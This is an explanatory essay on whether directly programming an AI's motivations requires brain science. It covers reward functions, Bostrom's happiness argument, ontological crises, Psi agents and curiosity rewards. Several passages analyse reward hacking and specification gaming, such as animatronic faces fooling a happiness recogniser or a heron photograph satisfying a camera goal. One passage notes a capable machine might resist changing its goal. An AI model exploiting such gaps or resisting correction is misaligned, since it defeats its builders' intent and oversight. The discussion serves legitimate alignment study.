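# Whether programming a mind's interests requires a low-level understanding of minds and brains

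## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Motivation is whatever in a system makes it pursue some outcomes or activities rather than others. Animals have some from the start. A newborn mammal, for example, seeks milk and warmth before it has learned anything about either. An artificial agent has none until its builders supply it. They can write a goal into the program, write a rule that scores the program's behaviour, train the program on examples, or edit the internals of a trained network. Some people hold that nobody can directly program what an artificial mind cares about until science knows how brains implement interest and motivation.

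Suppose an engineer wants to build a machine that is interested in birds. Left alone in a park without instructions, it would point its camera at a heron before a litter bin, return the next day to see whether the eggs had hatched, and spend its idle time working out why the swifts had left. An interest is a lasting tendency to attend to, explore and value a particular subject or kind of thing. A machine that photographs birds only because its owner ordered it to has a motivation to obey, but no interest in birds. If the machine also returns to its charger whenever the battery runs low, because its maker designed it to, it has a drive, which is a built-in source of motivation that is present before learning. Hunger and curiosity are the usual examples in animals.

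### The argument in steps

The case for the claim runs roughly as follows.

1. To program a motivation directly, a programmer has to write it in terms that the mechanism producing motivation uses.
2. A programmer can write in those terms only after learning how the mechanism works.
3. The best-known minds with motivations are brains.
4. A programmer must therefore first learn how brains produce motivation.

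Step 1 is hard to dispute. An engineer can type "interest = birds" into a file, but the line has no effect unless another part of the program reads it and acts differently as a result. If the machine's representation of a bird is a pattern of numbers spread over a network, the word "birds" does not identify that pattern. Step 2 is less precise than it sounds, because knowing how a mechanism works can mean knowing a great deal about it or very little. A person who turns up a thermostat acts on the mechanism in its own terms but needs to know only which way to turn the dial.

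The argument changes subject between steps 2 and 4, from the mechanism of the mind being built to the mechanism of brains. Step 3 is only about which minds are familiar, so the argument needs another premise to connect the two. One candidate is that the new mind will work like a brain. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, this is roughly what future general AI will be like in the view of Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher who divides the brain into a part that learns and a mostly innate part that steers it. Another candidate is that the only way to find out what a motivational mechanism has to do is to study one that already exists.

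*The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of the neuroscientist David Marr's 1982 book on vision, contains an example that gives some reason to doubt both. A child who adds two numbers from right to left, carrying where necessary, may be using the same procedure as a supermarket cash register. The register's designers needed to understand addition, which they could do without studying the child's brain. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether motivation, like addition, has a theory of its own that holds for any machine.

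The gap before step 4 leaves the claim open to three readings. The strong reading is that one must understand brains. The middle reading is that one must understand the mechanism of the new mind, whatever it consists of, so brain research matters only if the new mind resembles a brain. The weak reading is that people can install a motivation without such understanding, but cannot predict what it will lead to or verify that it is the one they wanted.

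Different evidence would count against each reading. A single machine with a directly programmed motivation, built by people who had taken nothing from neuroscience, would refute the strong reading. Somebody would refute the middle reading by altering a mechanism and getting the intended motivation without understanding how the mechanism works. Neither case would refute the weak reading, which fails only if people without that understanding can reliably predict what the bird machine will do in places where they never tried it.

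### Reinforcement learning and its vocabulary

Much of the dispute uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from a score. At each step the program, or agent, observes its situation, acts, and receives a single number, the reward. Over many rounds, training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward in the long run. Psychologists used the term "reinforcement" long before computer scientists did. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes applies the term "reinforcement learning" to brains, but he says that whether it fits is controversial among neuroscientists and thinks much of the disagreement is about how broadly to define it.

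The reward function is the rule that scores what happens to a learning system and so determines what it is trained to do. For the bird machine, it might give one point whenever the camera records a species for the first time that day, and nothing otherwise. Even a very short rule can have a large effect on what the system learns. Byrnes's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the programmer swaps the signs, the program gets better at losing.

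A value function is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or plan. In the usual notation, the total reward that follows a given moment is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a situation is the G that the agent can expect, on average, from there. Take γ as 0.9 and imagine a bench beside a reedbed, where a new species always appears on the third step and nothing else earns a point. Reaching the bench earns no reward at all, yet its value is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1, or 0.81, and an agent with an accurate value function will go and wait there. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a chess example in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel: a player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, without playing the game to its end.

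Reward and value can differ for the same action. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of a highly addictive drug. The brain's reward function would score the drug as good, but many people refuse to try it because their value function, a learned estimate of where an action leads, scores it as bad. When an agent chooses among plans, it pursues what its value function scores highly. The reward function affects that choice only indirectly, through earlier training, so a programmer who has written the reward function has not yet specified the agent's motivation.

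The remaining term is the world model, the learned internal representation that a system uses to predict and plan. The bird machine's world model would contain the fact that swifts leave at the end of summer, along with whatever pattern stands for "bird". An engineer who writes the reward function before training cannot refer to that pattern because it does not exist yet.

### Direct and indirect ways of setting a motivation

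Direct programming means fixing a motivation by writing or altering the mechanism that produces it. Training, teaching and instructing are the indirect methods. Applied to the bird machine, the options look like this:

| Method | What the engineer does | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a goal in code | Writes a test for what counts as a bird, and a planner that prefers plans leading to more of them | Direct |
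| Writing a reward function | Writes the rule that awards a point for each new species, then lets the machine learn | Direct, at one remove |
| Editing a trained system | Finds the network's internal pattern for birds and changes the network so that the pattern weighs more in its choices | Direct |
| Training on examples or feedback | Shows the machine what keen birdwatchers do, or marks its attempts as better and worse | Indirect |
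| Instructing in words | Tells the finished machine to take an interest in birds | Indirect |

The reward function is hard to classify in this scheme. The engineer writes every line of it, but it affects the machine's choices only through learning. *Reward Function Design* distinguishes designing a reward function, which requires executable code, from planning an AI's motivations, which is usually done in ordinary language. Byrnes adds that anyone who had fully expressed the desired motivation in code would hardly need reinforcement learning, and could put the motivation directly into the part of the program that plans. It seems fairest to count a reward function as direct programming of a drive and indirect shaping of any interest that develops from it.

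### What "low-level" can mean

The term "low-level understanding" in the claim needs a definition. Marr held that one has to understand an information-processing device at three levels. The top level is what the device computes and why. A cash register adds, and addition is the right operation because it fits what shoppers expect of a bill, such as that the order of the goods doesn't change the total. The middle level is the representation and the algorithm, such as Arabic numerals added column by column with carrying. The bottom level is the physical device.

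Hunger can be described at the same three levels. At the top level, hunger makes food more worth pursuing as the body's reserves fall, because an animal that began to look for food only when starving would often be too late. The middle level is a procedure. A simplified version compares a signal of the body's reserves with a target and uses the shortfall to set how rewarding food is. The bottom level is the cells and chemicals that carry out the procedure. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* places the brain's reward function, including the rule that eating when hungry is good, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, two evolutionarily old regions deep in the brain. A robot that heads for its charger when its voltage drops shares the top level with a hungry rat and could share the middle one, but its physical parts are entirely different.

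Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, stress that Marr's top level, which concerns why a mechanism does what it does, includes the environment in which the mechanism has to work. Sutskever made an observation at this level when he told Patel that hunger guides people badly in a world with plenty of food. A complete wiring diagram of the hypothalamus would not reveal this fault by itself, because the fault is a mismatch between the mechanism and the food supply.

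Marr's three levels are different kinds of analysis of the same mechanism, and Bechtel and Shagrir warn against reading them as a ladder from wholes down to ever smaller parts. "Low-level" could therefore mean the physical level alone, or the physical level together with the procedure. If it means the physical level alone, the strong reading looks weak, because one algorithm can run in very different materials. Marr mentions a machine built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that plays noughts and crosses. The claim is more plausible in the wider sense, which is the one worth testing. In that sense, low-level understanding is knowledge of the parts and steps that carry out a function, as opposed to knowledge of what the function is.

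A procedure, unlike a cell, can be implemented in different materials. Bechtel and Shagrir describe a pattern that biologists have found in gene regulation, in which two components inhibit each other. In computer models, this pattern can act as a switch that turns on only when the input is strong and turns off only when the input has fallen much lower. An engineer could use such a switch to make a robot start charging when its battery is nearly empty and continue until it is nearly full. The engineer might learn the pattern from a brain, but could equally learn it from a cell or a textbook.

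Marr thought the top level was the most important, but he did not think it made the other two unnecessary. He compared a scientist who looks only at neurons to explain perception with one who looks only at feathers to explain how birds fly. Feathers make sense, he argued, only to someone who already knows some aerodynamics.

Engineers know a trained network best at the top level, that of its training objective. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) observes that people write a language model's objective explicitly, while the procedures inside the model emerge from training and are hard to read. The objective alone supports some predictions. A system trained to predict the next word should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where that ought not to matter. In one experiment the paper reports, GPT-4, a model from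 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. This prediction succeeded without low-level understanding, so it bears on the weak reading, but it concerns counting mistakes and gives little evidence about what a model will pursue.

The middle reading has a further ambiguity, because "the mechanism of the new mind" may mean a learning process that its builders understand or a trained network that they mostly do not, and a defender of this reading has to say which. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes how earlier researchers applied Marr's levels to the Deep Q-Network, a reinforcement learning system. The top level was the task of turning observations into actions that maximise reward, the middle level was the learning algorithm, and the bottom level was software choices such as the network's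 architecture. Engineers know all of this because they chose it, but it describes how the network learns. The paper argues that the three levels yield only trivial statements about the trained network until somebody has interpreted what its internal activity represents.

### Who leans which way

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell comes close to the claim in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*. She disputes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. She finds no support in psychology or neuroscience for an intelligence that has no goals until people insert them, and thinks a generally intelligent machine would more likely have to develop its goals through a social and cultural upbringing. She thinks matching such machines to human values will require a broad scientific theory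 of intelligence. Such a theory need not be a theory of brains, so her argument does not commit her to the strong reading.

Other writers treat the brain as a source of designs. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) suggests inferring the reward functions that human brains implement, building the relevant ones into AI systems and leaving out those behind aggression or power-seeking. The essay in Asterisk argues that AI research has largely mastered architectures and learning rules but has barely explored which training signals to use, and that neuroscience could help with this. It also sees a possible research programme in the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's hopes for something like a maternal instinct in AI. Byrnes wants researchers to study how the brain's reward function produces compassion, but he also welcomes ideas from outside biology. All of these proposals make brain research useful,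 but they don't establish that it is necessary.

On the other side, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in 2019 that simple general methods with enormous computing power have beaten hand-crafted designs, whether or not the designs came from the brain. He called this the "bitter lesson." In a passage from his 2015 book *The Technological Singularity*, quoted by a reader beneath *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Murray Shanahan sees no logical need for a general AI to behave as if it had empathy or emotion. He holds that a suitably designed reward function would assure its benevolence, though he considers such a function extremely difficult to design. Byrnes replies that Shanahan seems to conflate the reward function with the machine's goals. Even according to the essay in Asterisk, Byrnes's model of the brain has little to offer AI safety if large language models turn out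 to be enough for general intelligence.

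## Writing a goal directly in code

The most literal way to program a motivation is to write down which outcomes are good and attach a planner that looks for ways to bring them about. Decision theorists have a standard form for such a goal, the utility function, which gives every outcome a number according to how good it is. Unlike a value function, the utility function comes from the programmer and not from learning. The planner also needs an estimate of how likely each outcome is after each action. It combines the two like this:

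EU(a) = P(o₁ | a) × U(o₁) + P(o₂ | a) × U(o₂) + …

EU(a) is the expected utility of action a, P(o₁ | a) is the probability of outcome o₁ if the machine takes that action, and U(o₁) is the utility of that outcome. The machine takes the action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the bird machine's utility function assigns 10 to seeing a bittern, 2 to seeing a mallard and 0 to seeing nothing. The machine has a 30% chance of seeing a bittern at the reedbed and a 90% chance of seeing a mallard at the pond, and otherwise it sees nothing. The reedbed has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 = 3 and the pond has 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the machine goes to the reedbed. If somebody cuts the reeds and the chance of a bittern falls to 10%, the reedbed's expected utility falls to 1 and the machine goes to the pond, although its utility function hasn't changed. The programmer writes the goal once, and the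 machine can keep learning about the world without any change to the goal.

This utility function is a table with three entries, but a realistic one could not be a table. If 300 yes-or-no facts describe the park, such as whether the gate is open, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible states, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In *Machines learning values*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2020) similarly observes that a vast number of different particle arrangements would all look like the same chair, so even a superintelligence could not keep track of every way the world might be. The utility function therefore has to be a rule that depends on only a few features of an outcome. "Count the bird species in view" is such a rule, but a computer can apply it only if the program contains a test for whether something is a bird.

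### Bostrom's argument

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. The AI's utility function must score possible worlds by how much happiness they contain, but no programming language has "happiness" as a basic term. The programmer could define it through other human concepts, such as enjoyment or human nature, but the language lacks those too, so the definitions must continue until they reach "mathematical operators and addresses pointing to the contents of individual memory registers."

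Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom says that explicitly coding human goals seems "hopelessly out of reach". Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, quotes this and extends it to much simpler goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Petersen asks whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they would snap when first used. Showing the machine a paperclip and asking for more things like it doesn't help much, because somebody still has to say in which respects they should be alike. The bird machine raises similar questions about eggs, stuffed herons and penguins on television. A programmer can answer any one of these questions with another line of code, but there will always be some that nobody thought of.

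A planner that searches widely for high scores tends to exploit such gaps, which a person would fill with common sense. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a simple system to recognise happy faces, voices and gestures, then build a powerful one that brings about as many of them as it can. Soares expects the powerful system to mass-produce cheap animatronic figures that set off the recogniser. The goal contains no term for size or moral worth, so the planner will sacrifice both for a higher count. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

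Bostrom's argument does not depend on how brains produce motivation. Neuroscience might still help with his example, because happiness is a state of people with brains and the programmer has to specify which states qualify. But that knowledge concerns what the goal is about, as ornithology does for the programmer of the bird machine. Neither subject explains how the machine's own motivation should work, which the planner handles.

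### The bird machine with and without labels

The problem disappears if the programmer also writes the world. Imagine a simulated park in which every object has a record giving its kind, its species, its position and when the machine last saw it. Nests have an extra entry for whether the eggs have hatched. The programmer can now write an interest in birds as a formula:

U = b + 3n + 2q

Here b is the number of birds in view, n is the number of species in view for the first time that day, and q is the number of nests whose fate the machine discovers on this visit. A pond with two familiar mallards scores 2. A reedbed with one heron, the first of the day, scores 1 + 3 = 4. A nest with one familiar parent and newly hatched chicks scores 1 + 2 = 3. Litter bins score 0. The machine therefore visits the heron first, then the nest, then the pond, and starts again the next day. This amounts to a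 crude interest in birds. The programmer used no neuroscience to create it, but had to enter the label "bird" by hand in each bird's record.

In a real park, nobody supplies the records. Suppose instead that the machine learns a world model by predicting what its camera will show next, and that the model's state at any moment is a list of 4,096 numbers. If the model accurately predicts that the grey shape by the water will take off when a dog comes near, it has learned something about herons. But none of the numbers has a label. One might rise for herons but also for plastic bags in the wind, while information about pigeons might be spread over hundreds of numbers that also carry information about the light. Code that looks for objects whose kind is "bird" will therefore find no such entry.

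A programmer who assigns utilities by hand has to understand the agent's ontology, meaning the things and states in its model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) points out that programmers usually understand an ontology they designed but may not understand one the agent learned. They can avoid this difficulty by defining the goal over the machine's raw inputs, whose format stays the same. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, does this by maximising a reward signal, and a reward function for a learning system can also be defined over raw inputs. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because builders care about the outside world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate. For example, a bird machine whose goal is defined over its camera image could satisfy that goal with a photograph of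 a heron.

Another possibility is to train a recogniser. Soares compares the problem to finding cats in a video, where writing the test by hand is difficult if not impossible, but engineers can train a system on labelled examples. The same method would give the bird machine a usable "bird" variable without anyone working out how the network computes it. The programmer would still write the formula by hand, but training would determine what "bird" means in it.

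### When the model of the world changes

Even if the programmer finds the right variables and writes the goal in terms of them, the machine may later replace its world model with a better one. The utility function would still refer to things in the old model, a problem de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. His first example is an agent that models the world using classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it is no longer obvious how to evaluate the goal.

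He also works through a case small enough to compute. An agent's model contains a corridor with four positions. The agent can step left or right and can observe only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions, for which its utility function has no entries. De Blanc's remedy is a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one. The agent scores a new state by translating it and looking up the old score:

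U_new(s) = U_old(φ(s))

If the map is uncertain, the agent averages over the possible translations. To choose φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model predict the other's movements and observations as accurately as possible. He ran a simple search ten times from random starting points. In the best result, φ matches the two ends of the new corridor to the two ends of the old one, the new second position to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. The new middle position has no counterpart, so φ divides it about equally between the old second and third. The right end keeps its utility of 1 and every other position gets 0, as one would hope.

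But the result depends on the goal. If the goal had been to stand in the second position, the same map would give the new second position full utility and the middle position about half. Whether that is right depends on what the programmer meant by "the second position", and neither model contains that information. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies.

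*Ontology identification*, a tutorial on the forum LessWrong, describes a standard thought experiment in AI safety about a machine built to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. The goal is convenient because, unlike "happiness", it seems to have an exact definition: maximize the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. In the tutorial, the problem arises when the machine's model uses the atomic physics of around 1900, while the real universe is nuclear and quantum-mechanical.

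Soares describes what might happen when such a machine discovers protons, neutrons and electrons. The code that finds carbon atoms may find none in the new model, so every future in that model scores zero. If the machine gives the new physics a probability of 99.999%, its plans differ in expected utility only because of the remaining 0.001% chance that basic carbon atoms exist somewhere after all, and that chance determines everything the machine does. A person can see that the programmers meant a nucleus with six protons when they wrote "carbon". Soares thinks researchers will probably need a better understanding of programs that model the world at several levels at once to get a machine to make that inference.

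That is a question about learning algorithms. Research on human minds could contribute, since de Blanc suggests finding out how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes. But he asks for the algorithm people use, which he suggests might help in building agents with human values.

### Where hand-written motivation works

Board games avoid these problems because the programmer's description of the world is complete and never changes. A few lines of code can define a win at chess in terms of the pieces on 64 squares. Petersen uses AlphaZero to show how much can follow from such a goal. Its builders gave it the rules of chess, and after a few hours of play against itself it valued its queen above its knights. But it values the queen only as a means to winning, and will sacrifice her whenever that wins the game.

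Researchers have also hand-written more lifelike motivations in cognitive architectures, which are programs that model perception, memory, needs and action together. One family follows Psi theory, which the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his group at the University of Bamberg have developed for more than 40 years. Volkmer and Alsabah (2022), in *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior*, built a simulated society of Psi agents that search for food, make friends and fight. Each agent has five needs: energy, pain avoidance, affiliation, certainty and competence. The program models each need as a leaking tank, and the agent acts to bring the tank's level back to a target.

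At every time step, the program lowers the level of each tank by the amount it leaks, weakens the agent's memories of places and other agents, registers what is nearby, and handles calls for food or help. It then determines whether the agent should change what it is doing. An agent with no energy left loses a point of health.

The decision is simple arithmetic. Suppose an agent is exchanging news with a friend when the leak lowers its energy from 0.66 to 0.60 and its affiliation from 0.51 to 0.50. Every target is 1, and the other three tanks are full. Volkmer and Alsabah used the weights, the equal mix in the competence factor and the switching threshold below. The other numbers are invented for illustration.

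| | Go to a known food site | Go on exchanging news |
|---|---|---|
| Gap × weight of the need | 0.40 × 2 = 0.80 | 0.50 × 1 = 0.50 |
| × satisfaction expected from the plan | 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.30 |
| Competence factor: average of the competence tank and the plan's chance of success | (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.80 | (1 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.95 |
| Strength of the motive | 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32 | 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285 |

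A new motive has to be stronger than the current one by more than 0.02, which stops the agent from switching back and forth between two plans of nearly equal strength. Since 0.32 is greater than 0.305, the agent goes to eat, even though its affiliation tank is further from its target. If the agent saw food close by, the program would add an urgency bonus to the plan before multiplying by the competence factor. Eating refills the energy tank, and the agent can then return to its friend.

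The designers of this agent used a good deal of psychology and almost no neuroscience. The list of needs comes from Dörner's theory. The memory rule, in which bad experiences fade faster than good ones, follows psychological studies of forgetting. Volkmer and Alsabah used trial and error to choose the distributions from which they drew the leaks. *PSI* (Dörner and Güss, 2013) relates the theory to particular brain areas, but the calculation in the table doesn't use those links.

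MicroPsi, Joscha Bach's extension of Psi, adds more learning. According to *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits*, MicroPsi's designers fix a set of demands in advance, and moving towards a demand's target produces a pleasure signal. The program uses that signal to associate the demand with the situation that satisfied it, so the designers write the drive by hand and the program learns the particular goals. Ron Sun's CLARION, a related architecture, combines fast motivational signals with slower, symbolic goals.

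Volkmer and Alsabah wrote every need and plan themselves, so they knew the mechanism completely, but they still could not predict everything their agents would do. They expected more fighting between two hostile groups than they saw, and were surprised when a few agents made friends in the other group. They also could not explain why agents preferred exchanging news about places to exchanging news about each other, when both were about equally satisfying. This complicates the weak reading of the claim, which ties prediction to understanding.

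An engineer could quickly give a Psi agent an interest in birds by adding a sixth tank that leaks slowly and refills at every sighting. In a simulation the game engine reports the sighting, but elsewhere the program needs some way to recognise a bird, so the problem of labels comes back. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) proposes a design for chatbots that has the same problem. Its agents would keep needs such as competence, affiliation and nurturing within acceptable ranges, because an agent that maximised nurturing forever would be a pathological caretaker. Storing "nurturing" as a number is easy, but the program also has to judge from a conversation whether the user needs care and is getting it, and no short piece of code can do that.

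### Language models and the word "happiness"

The computer scientist Ernest Davis rejected Bostrom's argument long before chatbots were common. In a passage quoted in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 20*, he argues that an AI clever enough to manipulate people would need to understand human morality, and that if it does, getting it to comply should not be very difficult. He proposes naming some admirable dead people and telling the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He grants that this is impossible until an AI has very powerful understanding.

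Language models now have much of the understanding that Bostrom had in mind. A model asked whether a permanent drugged stupor is what people mean by a happy life will answer no and give reasons. Some writers on AI safety conclude that Bostrom's difficulty has largely gone, because networks that are far from superintelligent already contain a usable representation of happiness. They argue that a task nobody knew how to begin in 2014 is now possible to begin, though still difficult. They don't claim that a machine will automatically pursue happiness as people understand it.

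Critics answer that Bostrom was never worried that a capable AI would fail to understand its programmers' intentions. Soares notes that people know natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, yet they still use contraceptives. A machine could likewise know exactly what its programmers intended and still pursue the goal they wrote.

Bostrom can also be defended on grounds of timing. He was considering programmers who have to write the goal before the machine has learned anything, when it contains no representation of happiness for the code to refer to. If they wait until it does, the machine may be capable enough to resist a change of goal. Bostrom knew that the order might be different. One method from his book, listed in *Superintelligence 20*, is "motivational scaffolding", which means starting the machine with temporary goals and replacing them once it has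 better concepts.

The timing reply seems right about the machine Bostrom described, but less relevant to the way engineers build AI today. They usually train a network to predict text first and shape its behaviour afterwards, so the network has the concept before anyone has to choose the goal. A programmer can then use that concept in a hand-written utility function. The planner would describe each predicted outcome in words, ask a language model whether the outcome contains a living bird, and score the answer. *Superintelligence 20* sketches much the same scheme, in which a system that understands human concepts identifies the action that would best serve a stated goal, and warns that the scheme isn't necessarily safe. Bostrom's chain of definitions still ends in memory registers, but training sets their contents and the programmer never has to read them.

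This counts against the middle reading, since the programmer can use the word "bird" successfully without knowing how the model represents birds. It is weaker evidence about powerful planners. A model that answers ordinary questions about birds correctly may still give wrong answers about strange outcomes that a planner has found because they score well, just as Hibbard's recogniser would have misjudged the animatronic figures. To connect the planner to the model's internal concept instead, an engineer would first have to find that concept in the model.

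The chess program refutes the strong reading as it stands, because its goal doesn't draw on neuroscience. A defender could fairly reply that winning at chess is very different from an interest in something outside the machine. To program an interest in birds, for example, the programmer needs access to the concept, which is still missing. The code must be able to refer to birds in a model that the machine has learned for itself, and keep referring to them when the model changes. Knowledge of brains would help with this only if brains contain a solution worth copying. They may, because a similar problem arises when genes build drives into an animal that hasn't yet learned what is in its world.

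## Writing drives and curiosity as a reward function

A programmer who can't refer to the concept of birds in a machine's learned world model can still write a rule that scores what happens and let the machine learn from the scores. Byrnes illustrates how the scores take effect with the example of a board-game program whose reward is reversed.

*We need a field of Reward Function Design* uses the example of a program that learns Reversi, a game in which players trap and flip each other's discs and whoever has more discs at the end wins. The program plays against itself, and the reward function scores each finished game +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The learning algorithm then raises the program's estimates for positions that led to a win and lowers them for positions that led to a loss. In the next game, the program prefers moves that lead to positions with higher estimates. After enough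 games, it learns to take the corners, because discs there can't be flipped. If the programmer swaps the two signs, the same algorithm learns to avoid the corners. If the first program becomes superhuman at Reversi, the second becomes superhuman at Anti-Reversi, where the player with fewer discs at the end wins.

The program's preference for or against corners is in its value function; neither version of the rule mentions them. An agent can therefore come to pursue something the programmer did not intend either because the rule rewards the wrong thing, such as a photograph of a heron, or because the rule is right but the learned estimate of value is wrong. For example, a bird machine trained in a park where all the birds gather near water may come to value ponds, and then look for ponds in a town where the only birds nest on roofs. Enough visits without reward would correct the estimate,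 but correcting it afterwards is little help if the first mistake is serious.

### Reward for prediction error

Reward can also be too rare to learn from. A program that starts with random actions may never reach its first point, and until it does, it has nothing to reinforce. One remedy is to add a second reward that the program generates for itself:

r = r_external + r_curiosity

In 1990 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program whose curiosity reward was proportional to the error in its own predictions. Schmidhuber (2008) explains in *Driven by Compression Progress* that the method relied on the optimistic assumption that a large error meant the program was about to learn something.

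Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, made the idea work on video images. One network turns each image s into a list of numbers, φ(s), called its features. A second network takes the current features and the action the agent has chosen, and predicts the features of the next image. The agent acts, the next image arrives, and the program computes

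r_curiosity = (η / 2) × ‖φ̂(next image) − φ(next image)‖²

where φ̂ is the prediction, φ is what the features turned out to be, η is a constant that sets the size of the reward, and the double bars stand for the distance between the two lists. The real lists had 288 numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the bird machine rolls towards a heron for the first time, predicts the features (0.2, 0.9) and gets (0.8, 0.1), because the heron has flown off. The differences are 0.6 and −0.8, their squares add up to 1, and with η = 1 the reward is 0.5. After many herons the prediction might miss by only 0.06 and −0.08, and the reward falls to 0.005. The programmer has written nothing about herons or flight, and the reward declines by itself as the machine learns.

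The choice of features matters a great deal. A program that predicts raw pixels will always make large errors on leaves moving in a breeze, because nobody can predict where each leaf will be. Pathak and colleagues therefore trained the feature network to work out, from two successive images, which action the agent had taken between them. Details that don't help with this task, such as the leaves, tend to drop out of the features. The aim was to keep only what the agent can control or what can affect it.

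Pathak and colleagues tested the method in a nine-room maze built from the game Doom, where the only external reward was one point for finding a vest. Starting 270 steps away by the best route, a standard learning algorithm never learned to reach the vest, while the same algorithm with the curiosity reward learned to reach it every time. From 350 steps away, about two-thirds of the agents with the curiosity reward succeeded. When they replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers, none of the agents found the vest, so the curiosity reward did not work merely by disrupting the agents' behaviour.

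In Super Mario Bros., the agent received no external reward. It still crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies, though nothing in the reward code concerned enemies. It probably learned this because an agent that dies early sees only the start of the level, which it can already predict. It couldn't get past a pit 38% of the way through the level, because jumping across required a particular sequence of 15 to 20 key presses that it never happened to try.

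A year later, Burda, Edwards and colleagues ran a larger experiment, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). They trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, and withheld both the score and the signal that a game had ended. With features learned from its actions, the curious agent outscored a randomly acting one in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the agent learned to keep the ball in play because the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated with every hit, while losing the last life restores the familiar full wall. Two curious agents playing Pong against each other developed rallies so long that they broke the game emulator.

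Burda and colleagues suggest that people design games to lead players from one new thing to the next, so an agent that looks for novelty will tend to make progress. In a few games, where novelty had little to do with score, the curious agent did worse than random play. A park isn't designed to reward exploration in this way, so the Atari results probably overstate how well the same code would do there.

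### The noisy TV

An agent rewarded for prediction errors can collect reward indefinitely from anything random. The standard example is a television showing white noise. The agent can't learn to predict the next frame, so it keeps getting rewarded and has no reason to leave. A coin that the agent could toss repeatedly would have the same effect.

Burda and colleagues had not seen this happen in their games, so they built an environment to test for it. They used a maze with nine rooms and a reward at the far end. Agents with curiosity usually learned to reach the goal, while agents without it never did. Then they added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

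Pathak and colleagues had earlier replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise, and their agent still found the vest every time. The results probably differ because their agent didn't control the noise. Features trained to identify the agent's actions can leave out static that no action affects, but they can't so easily leave out a television whose picture changes when the agent presses a button.

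The problem also appears in environments without a television. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) gave a prediction-error reward to an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms and whose rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. The agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it couldn't predict whether its next step would take it across, so crossing kept producing reward. It averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no curiosity reward.

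### Reward for learning progress

Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 1991, which was to reward improvement in the predictions and ignore the size of the errors. In his later formulation the program keeps a record of everything it has observed and tries to compress it. Prediction and compression are closely related, because a program that can predict part of the record doesn't need to store that part. The reward is the number of bits saved by learning:

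r_curiosity = C(old model, record) − C(new model, record)

C is the number of bits that a model needs to encode the record. Suppose the bird machine needs 10,000 bits to encode its record of the summer. It learns that swifts leave in August, which accounts for a run of empty skies, and its new model encodes the same record in 9,400 bits. The reward is 600. A recording of white noise takes as many bits after learning as before, so its reward is 0. A machine that sits in the dark also gets 0, because its record was already about as short as it could be. The old and new models have to encode the same record, since otherwise the reward would depend on how much had happened between the two measurements.

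This defines something as interesting if the learner is currently getting better at predicting it. The definition deals with the television, but the reward is hard to compute, because in principle the program must run the old and new models over its entire history every time it learns something. Schmidhuber's 1991 system avoided this by training a second network to predict how much the first would change. Noise kept producing errors but hardly changed the first network in the long run, so the second learned to predict little change from it. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues also built on learning progress in 2007. Even so, Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no computationally feasible way of measuring learning progress was known, and Burda and colleagues considered such methods too computationally demanding to scale easily.

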